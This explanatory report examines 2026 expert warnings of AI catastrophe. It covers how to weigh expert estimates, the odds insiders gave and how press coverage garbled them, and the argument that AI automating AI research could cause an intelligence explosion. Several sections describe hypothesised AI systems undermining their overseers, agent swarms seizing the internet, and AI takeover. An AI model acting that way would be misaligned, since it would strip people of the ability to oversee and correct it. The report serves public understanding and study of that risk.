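# Expert warnings of near-term AI catastrophe and how much they count as evidence

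## What the experts are estimating, and when an expert's word is evidence

Warnings of AI catastrophe are public statements by AI experts that the technology could kill much or all of humanity or end human control of the future. In 2026, people at the companies that build the most capable systems issued several such warnings, some with percentages and dates only a few years away. Other experts put the danger far lower, and some doubt that anyone can honestly give a percentage. AI has never caused a disaster of this kind, so past cases offer little help. What governments and the public believe about the risk therefore depends heavily on which experts they trust and whether they understand what those experts are estimating.

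The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as the Associated Press reporter Alex Veiga (2026) recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained that a machine that works faster than people can follow may do its damage before anyone sees a reason to switch it off. People had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, by Veiga's count. The Center for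 AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% this century could sign it as readily as someone who expects extinction within ten years. It is therefore good evidence that many experts take the possibility seriously, but poor evidence of how likely they think it is.

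### Four outcomes

Extinction means the death of all humans. Permanent disempowerment means humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. They might still live comfortably under AI systems they no longer control. Loss of control means AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, though the threshold for "large" varies between studies.

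These outcomes overlap but are not the same. Loss of control could end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, but some definitions also cover cases where people regain control at great cost. A global catastrophe could happen without any loss of control, for example if a terrorist group used a fully obedient AI system to design a pathogen. An estimate of "catastrophe from AI" may include that case, while an estimate of "loss of control" leaves it out.

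Loss of control is the least settled of the terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report discusses only active loss of control, where AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, and not the passive kind, where a society relies on AI for so many decisions that humans gradually lose control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible, whereas several expert reports describe a situation with no clear way to regain control.

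Stix and colleagues propose a scale for loss of control based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. Deviations, the lowest level, cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the standard case. They left disempowerment off the scale because its nature is too uncertain. If an expert gives a percentage for "loss of control" without defining it, the estimate could refer to anything from a damaging but containable emergency to human extinction.

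In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance of catastrophe were much higher than estimates of the chance of extinction. The organisers asked specialists in several kinds of global risk, and forecasters with good records on short-range questions, about disasters from any cause, including nuclear weapons, disease and AI. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median forecaster gave 9% and 1%. Reporting the catastrophe figures as the chance of extinction would more than triple the specialists' estimate and multiply the forecasters' by nine. No single ratio would correct the mistake for both groups, because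 they differ on how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction.

### Time span, condition and whose belief it is

A probability also needs a deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, forecasters and the public from May and June 2026. The threshold is again more than 10% of people dying within five years, but here the deaths must occur in an AI-related catastrophe. If AI progress is slow, the median expert estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, so the estimate for 2100 is 25 times the one for 2030.

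The condition "if AI progress is slow" matters about as much as the date. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans across intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. For that scenario, the median expert's figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

To get an overall figure from conditional ones, a forecaster weights each by the chance that its condition comes true. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures for 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and treats these as the only possibilities. If the forecaster gives rapid progress a one-in-four chance, the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. With a three-in-four chance of rapid progress, it is 8%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still report overall figures that differ by a factor of two, because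 they disagree about the pace of research.

Estimates of the risk of extinction usually assume that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A person who says superintelligence would probably kill everyone has not said whether or when they expect a company to build it. The estimates also depend on whether people try to prevent the disaster, which often goes unstated. Some people describe what would happen if nobody tried, while others account for the precautions they expect.

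Two estimates can give the same probability but differ greatly in outcome, date and condition. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, as Veiga reports. His estimate is much more alarming than that of the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, who also gave 10%, but for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid progress.

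Finally, an expert's number may reflect only their own model or everything they know, including other people's opinions. *Independent impression*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, defines its subject as a belief formed without deference to what others believe. The opposite is an all-things-considered belief, which takes others' beliefs into account. An independent impression may still draw on arguments learned from other people, but it gives no weight to the mere fact that they hold a view. Suppose an engineer's own analysis points to a 40% chance of disaster, and she knows that equally able colleagues have looked at the same evidence and say 5%. Her independent impression is 40%, but her all-things-considered belief might be 15%, and she should bet using the latter.

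Both kinds of answer are legitimate, but they suit different uses. Independent impressions are better for pooling opinions, because each contains one person's own thinking. If ten researchers have already adjusted towards one another, averaging their answers counts the same views several times, and their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because it partly reflects deference. But a listener who takes a single independent impression as the speaker's final judgement may get a more extreme number than the speaker would defend. Experts seldom specify in public warnings which kind of answer they are giving.

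### Whose opinions

Four groups supply most of the estimates. Insiders are current or recent employees, executives or board members of a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. AI researchers at large are the scientists and engineers who publish on any AI topic, including some, such as medical imaging researchers, who may never have studied catastrophic risk.

Specialists in AI risk study the danger itself. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) highlights two figures from the field's early years. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, but it later turned to the dangers instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and later wrote *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience. People who already think the danger is real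 are more likely to enter such a field, so agreement within it is less surprising than it would be elsewhere.

Superforecasters are generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They have practice turning scattered evidence into percentages, and they were not required to know anything about AI.

These categories overlap. A safety researcher at Anthropic is an insider and a specialist in AI risk, and probably publishes as an AI researcher too. The word "expert" in a headline can refer to someone in any of these categories or in none of them. For example, the specialists in the 2022 tournament included experts on nuclear weapons or epidemics.

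### What a warning is worth

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the person would have been less likely to give it if the danger were small. Imagine a garage where the mechanic tells you that your brakes need replacing. From complaints and later inspections you know that he says this to 90% of customers whose brakes are worn, and also to 30% of customers whose brakes are fine. His verdict is three times as likely if your brakes are worn as if they are not. That number, three, is the likelihood ratio:

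likelihood ratio = P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)

Your odds after hearing the verdict should be your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If one car in five of your model and age has worn brakes, the odds start at 1 to 4. The mechanic's verdict has a ratio of 3, so it raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A second mechanic, on a fixed salary, also catches 90% of worn brakes but raises a false alarm with only 3% of sound ones. Her ratio is 30, so the same verdict from her raises the probability to 88%. A third mechanic tells every customer to buy new brakes. His ratio is 1, so his verdict leaves the odds at 1 to 4, even if he is sincere.

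Silence can be evidence by the same rule. The salaried mechanic fails to mention brakes to 10% of customers who need new ones and to 97% of those who do not, so her silence is good evidence that your brakes are fine. Likewise, if people inside an AI company see the same systems and do not warn, their silence counts as evidence against the danger, provided they would be free to speak.

No inspection records exist for warnings of human extinction, and nobody can measure how often researchers would raise the alarm if AI were safe. We can still ask how much more likely each warning would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. A critic who has condemned every new AI system for a decade would probably condemn the next one whatever it was like. A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from a researcher who had long dismissed the danger and changed her mind after seeing a particular experiment.

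In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between two specialists who contradict each other. He disagreed with the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described such reliance on experts as blind, because a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

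The experts' arguments are the obvious place to start, but they are the hardest evidence to use because only specialists can check many of the premises. A listener can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other leaves the main ones unanswered. Goldman counts that as a sign of superior knowledge, though not a conclusive one. He trusts quickness and polish far less, since a debater can acquire them through practice without knowing more about the subject.

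Agreement seems an easy substitute: count the experts on each side. Goldman objects with the case of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's word, and likelihood ratios show why. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim. The ratio for their joint opinion is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

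If Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, this second factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or one, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. If Y would agree with X 80% of the time when X is right and only 40% when X is wrong, the factor is two and the evidence doubles in strength. To agree more often when X is right, Y needs his own way of reaching or testing the conclusion, such as a separate experiment or a serious attempt to find holes in X's reasoning. Members of one discipline usually share teachers, journals and opinion leaders, so on Goldman's view a layperson can't assume their judgments are independent. This matters for AI warnings because many of the people who give them have read the same few books and worked at the same few companies.

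Credentials are another form of expert agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands how AI systems work, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether a future system could defeat human resistance, because that also depends on military power, biology and politics.

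To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may come from companies choosing to study their more promising products, but a reader would still be unwise to give praise from the two sources equal weight. By the same reasoning, a company-sponsored report that criticises the company's drug deserves extra attention. An AI executive's incentives are harder to read than a drug company's, since talk of enormous power may attract investors and talk of extinction may attract regulators. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole research community shares, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding, because an outsider who consults more members of that community will only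 hear the same thing again.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He gives the example of astronomers predicting a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in April 2130. Hardly anyone can check the prediction now, but anyone there will be able to on the day, and experts who are repeatedly right about such things must know something that others do not. This test doesn't work for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Survival is also only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of disaster within ten years, since that forecast implied a 90% chance of no disaster. Anyone who wants to judge these experts by their record therefore has to use their other predictions, such as the year in which AI would first manage a given task, and someone can be excellent at those while being quite wrong about whether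 the resulting systems will turn on people.

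## What insiders said in 2026

Public warnings from people at the leading AI companies grew more specific between July and November 2026, beginning with a request for ways to slow AI development and ending with odds of an AI takeover within three years. Reporters credited one researcher's estimate to another and often treated different outcomes as the same.

### The statements, July to November

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On the first day it had 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress running "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (the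 newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the letter shows that many insiders take the danger seriously, but not how likely they think it is. Signing was fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

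OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), went further in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. Internal results had given him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems were improving themselves. He believed no company had solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He expected further large jumps in ability over "the next few years", but he gave no probability, set no date for a disaster and did not mention extinction.

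Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post on X in which he wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Coxon plainly shared their fear, since he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But his sentence about AI killing us all describes what other people believe, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

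Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He attributed the general belief to colleagues as well, but gave the number only as his own view. His estimate is for human extinction in the strict sense by September 2036. He stated no conditions, so it presumably allows for whatever precautions he expects people to take. "More than 10%" is only a lower limit, so he might have had 12% or 40% in mind.

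Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote the same night in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks gave no figures for this, so it is one well-placed person's impression. If he is right, senior staff may be more worried because they know more. Or Anthropic, which has presented itself as the safety-minded company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, may have attracted especially worried people in its early years, who would now be its senior staff.

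Paul Christiano gave the most carefully specified estimate. He helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and on 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the company's directors. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) also quotes that phrase. Christiano treated mass death as a possible further step, writing that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "then most people could die". His 15% is therefore not an estimate of extinction, since it includes futures in which humans survive under AI rule and excludes disasters that people cause with AI they still control.

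Unusually, Christiano specified that the estimate was all-things-considered, so it makes some allowance for people who disagree with him. He cautioned that the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and his rough sense of how big the problem was, and he did not claim to have a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 and was no longer an insider, also spoke that day. Semafor reported that he called a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction "not unreasonable" on the BBC. He was accepting a number already in circulation, and neither Semafor nor Zeteo reports a time span for it.

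On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He warned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm might be able to seize control of the internet within 6 to 12 months, Veiga reports. He was describing what AI might be capable of, and gave no probability that it would happen. Taking over the internet could be a step towards ending human control of the future, but it is not the same thing. In January, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei had written that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", also without giving a probability.

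Christiano discussed the subject again in Toronto on 9 November, in the first of three public lectures. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. He said a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but he hoped the real risk was lower because governments might intervene.

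A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he described the risk as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said it would be well above 10% if companies went at full speed, without precautions that would slow them down much. He was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

| Who and when (2026) | Position | Outcome | Time span | Probability | Condition |
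|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,134 signatories, 28 July | Staff of frontier AI companies | AI beyond human understanding or control | None | None ("real risk") | AI research becomes automated |
| Jakub Pachocki, 6 September | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Rapid rise in machine intelligence with nobody prepared | Next few years | None | Development stays on its current path |
| Jacob Coxon, 8 September | Researcher leaving Anthropic | Everyone killed | By the end of the decade | None ("could") | None stated |
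| Evan Hubinger, 8 September | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Everyone killed | 10 years | More than 10% | None stated |
| Samuel Marks, 8 September | Safety team lead, Anthropic | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Next few years | None ("could") | None stated |
| Paul Christiano, 9 September | Board member, OpenAI Foundation | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | None: all things considered |
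| Geoffrey Hinton, 9 September | Former Google researcher | Extinction | None reported | 10% "not unreasonable" | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, 12 September | Chief executive, Anthropic | AI agents able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months | None ("might") | Companies do not spend more time on safeguards |
| Paul Christiano, 9 November | As above | AI takeover | 3 years | About 50% | Development as fast as possible |
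| Paul Christiano, 16 November | As above | AI takeover | 1 year | "More like" 10% than 1% | None stated; well above 10% at full speed |

### Who said what

The best-known estimate, a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade, is almost certainly Hubinger's, but many readers saw it credited to Coxon. Veiga, writing for the Associated Press on 14 September, attributed it to Coxon's social media posts. None of the Coxon posts quoted by Zeteo or Axios contains a percentage, and neither does the agency's first report on his resignation, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at "more than 10%". The reply appeared on X with Coxon's post embedded in it, so the two were easy to confuse. Veiga also referred to two former Anthropic safety researchers,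 but Coxon had worked on pretraining, and if Hubinger was the other one, he had not left.

Reporters also changed the outcomes and dates that insiders gave. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Hinton's older estimate of 10% to 20% as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe", but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives it as the chance of human extinction. Axios listed it beside Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might not involve any deaths. In its report on the three Anthropic researchers, Axios said they warned that AI could destroy humans this decade, although more than half of Hubinger's ten-year period falls in the 2030s.

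According to the subtitle of Wells's article, Christiano said that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the lecture as Wells quotes it, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That claim is alarming but weaker, because a cause of death with a 25% probability can be the most likely one if every other cause is less likely.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more precise than Christiano's remark to Patel. Even his September estimate of 4% is arguably "more like" 10% than 1%, since 10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. The remark alone therefore does not prove that he had raised his estimate, but what he said around it suggests that he had. He called the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming", and Constantin reports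 that a recent run of mathematical results by AI had helped change his view.

### Putting the figures on a yearly scale

A 10% risk over ten years and a 15% risk over three are hard to compare at a glance. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. If the total risk over the n years is p, that chance also equals 1 − p, which gives

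r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Hubinger's "more than 10%" over ten years averages at least about 1.05% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). Christiano's 15% over three years averages 5.3% a year. His 50% over the same period, which assumes that companies develop AI as fast as they can, averages 20.6% a year. Hinton's 10% has no deadline, so it can't be converted to a yearly rate. Over ten years it would match Hubinger's minimum, and over a century it would be about 0.1% a year.

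These are averages, and the people who gave the estimates may not think the risk is the same every year. Christiano evidently thought it would rise, since a steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), not 15%. To reach 15%, the risk must rise to an average of about 5.9% a year in the second and third years, assuming the first passes safely. Hubinger did not break his 10% down by year. If he thought superintelligence was five years away and nothing could kill everyone before then, his estimate would mean no risk for the first five years and about 2.1% a year for the next five.

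Converted to a yearly rate, Christiano's September estimate is 5.3%, about five times Hubinger's minimum, but the two estimates cover different outcomes. Christiano was estimating permanent loss of control, which people might survive, whereas Hubinger's minimum is for everyone dying. The comparison depends on how likely Christiano thinks it is that loss of control would kill everyone. If he thinks the chance is one in five, his yearly figure for that outcome would be about 1.05%, the same as Hubinger's minimum. If he thinks it is nearly certain, he is far more pessimistic than that minimum. He has written that "most people could die", which leaves open how likely he thinks it is that everyone would.

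The outcomes can also happen at different times. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between when human decisions stop mattering, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. Years could pass between them. If AI escaped human control for good in 2028 and the last people died in 2040, the loss of control would fall within the three years of Christiano's estimate, but the extinction would fall outside the ten years of Hubinger's.

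### Three claims that coverage ran together

Hubinger's short post made three claims: that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, that the chance of this is more than 10%, and that the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Much of the coverage treated them as one claim, although the evidence for each is different. For example, Coxon wrote about what AI developers believe, but Forlini's (2026) headline, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented this as Coxon's own claim about what AI could do.

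There is good evidence that many insiders hold this belief. Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, another safety researcher, confirmed Coxon's account while still employed at Anthropic. Benton called it "broadly accurate". Zeteo collected similar posts from people with experience elsewhere. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called the sentiment common among her peers. These people know their own views and what colleagues tell them. It is unclear how widespread the belief is, because people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply, and many of the replies came from one company. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he did not know his probability of "literal extinction", though he found the pace of development terrifying.

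The September posts contain little direct evidence that the belief is true. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom Forlini quotes, objected that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. Outsiders are left knowing only that informed people are worried. Each new colleague who agrees is more evidence of what insiders believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since colleagues seldom reach their views independently. The size of Coxon's audience adds no evidence, because, as Lichtenberg points out, a claim can spread through repetition whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg notes that Coxon's posts drew over 100 million views within days, while a similar warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, drew about one million in its first two days.

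Insiders are much closer to being direct witnesses on whether an adequate plan exists. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and would be among the first to know of a plan, wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Pachocki reached a similar view at a rival company. Still, the lack of a plan does not settle how likely extinction is, because there may be time to find one if superintelligence is decades away, but perhaps not if it is a year away, as Christiano thought it might be.

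Coxon also accused the companies of behaving irresponsibly, but he had less support for this claim. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that in his four months at Anthropic he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Hubinger agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan, but believed that Anthropic was "trying its best".

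## The first step of the argument: AI that speeds up AI research

The people who issued the 2026 warnings thought catastrophe could come soon because they expected AI to take over the work of building better AI. Until now, progress has depended on how many skilled researchers a company could hire and how fast they worked. If AI systems did the research, each improvement would give the company more or better researchers, who could find the next improvement sooner. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in AI ability that would follow if each gain sped up the next.

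Christiano's September statement relied on this loop. He thought AI might be able to do all AI research within several months or several years. He wrote that the world could then see more algorithmic progress within six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The loop runs inside AI companies, so it would not depend on the rest of the economy adopting the technology.

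The loop could also lose speed. Better AI does research faster, but the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work.

### The condition for acceleration

Software efficiency is how much ability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied where past gains came from by training small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or nearly doubled each year. Larger models may have gained more or less.

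Let A stand for software efficiency and R for all the research done so far. A simple model of the loop is

A = R^r

where r measures how well research pays off. To double A, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Now suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to A. After each doubling of A the research goes twice as fast, so the time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

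2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The loop speeds up only if r is above 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the research is done twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the usual way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while a company doubles its research effort once, r is 2. The estimates are very uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The table shows how much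 the outcome varies across that range if the first doubling takes six months and r never changes.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

In reality r would probably fall as the best ideas ran out, and software can't become more efficient without limit. The table also shows that an r above 1 is not enough for the explosion Christiano described. At r = 1.2, ten doublings would fit into six months only if the first took less than a month. Full automation would therefore have to make research much faster right at the start, for example by letting a company run many thousands of capable AI researchers at once.

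### Whether scarce computing power breaks the loop

Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. New chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the supply of chips would hardly grow during a fast intelligence explosion. In the model above, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but if they share the same chips they may do much less than that. Suppose doubling their number raises research output by only 41%, a factor of 2^(1/2). Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, and the loop speeds up only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

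Some economists hold the stronger view that extra research labour achieves little unless computing power grows just as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence rules this out. Progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled in speed, and he attributes this to extra labour from AI, since the growth of computing power had not sped up. But he thinks computing power could still become the limit later, when there are far more AI researchers, a possibility he always found more plausible. He writes that an intelligence explosion "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast as before.

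Chips also affect the estimates of r. Some discoveries help large models much more than small ones, so part of their measured benefit comes from companies training ever larger models. In an example Davidson invented, a company's 2026 methods match what its 2025 methods could have done with 3.3 times as much computing power, but the gain is only 2.5 times when the new methods are tested at the 2025 scale. He expects the correction to be small in practice. A correction as large as the one in this example, though, would lower an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.91, from just above the dividing line to just below it. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the matter.

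### How much AI speeds up research now

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of its research in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.) The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

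Kahn describes the 3.1 days as research output, but the company calls it "effort". An agent can work for three days on something a person would have finished in one, or would never have tried. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning.

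OpenAI also said it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months later. Such a system would set its own questions and run experiments with less human input. But if people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most five times as fast, however quickly the AI did the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up from 18 November, still describes its agents' performance as uneven.

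The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

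The factor of two is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

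The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That fits a doubling in speed, with AI accounting for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3. The estimate led the group to shift its forecasts for AI that can replace human researchers to 2027. But because the estimate relies on METR's figures, it doesn't independently confirm them, and it is wrong if METR misjudged the speed-up or its cause.

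Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. She read its report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

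There is a rival explanation for the doubling. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. That was when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nobody credited AI agents then, because they were not good enough to help much. Anthropic's models show a similar break in late 2025, so the company may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.)

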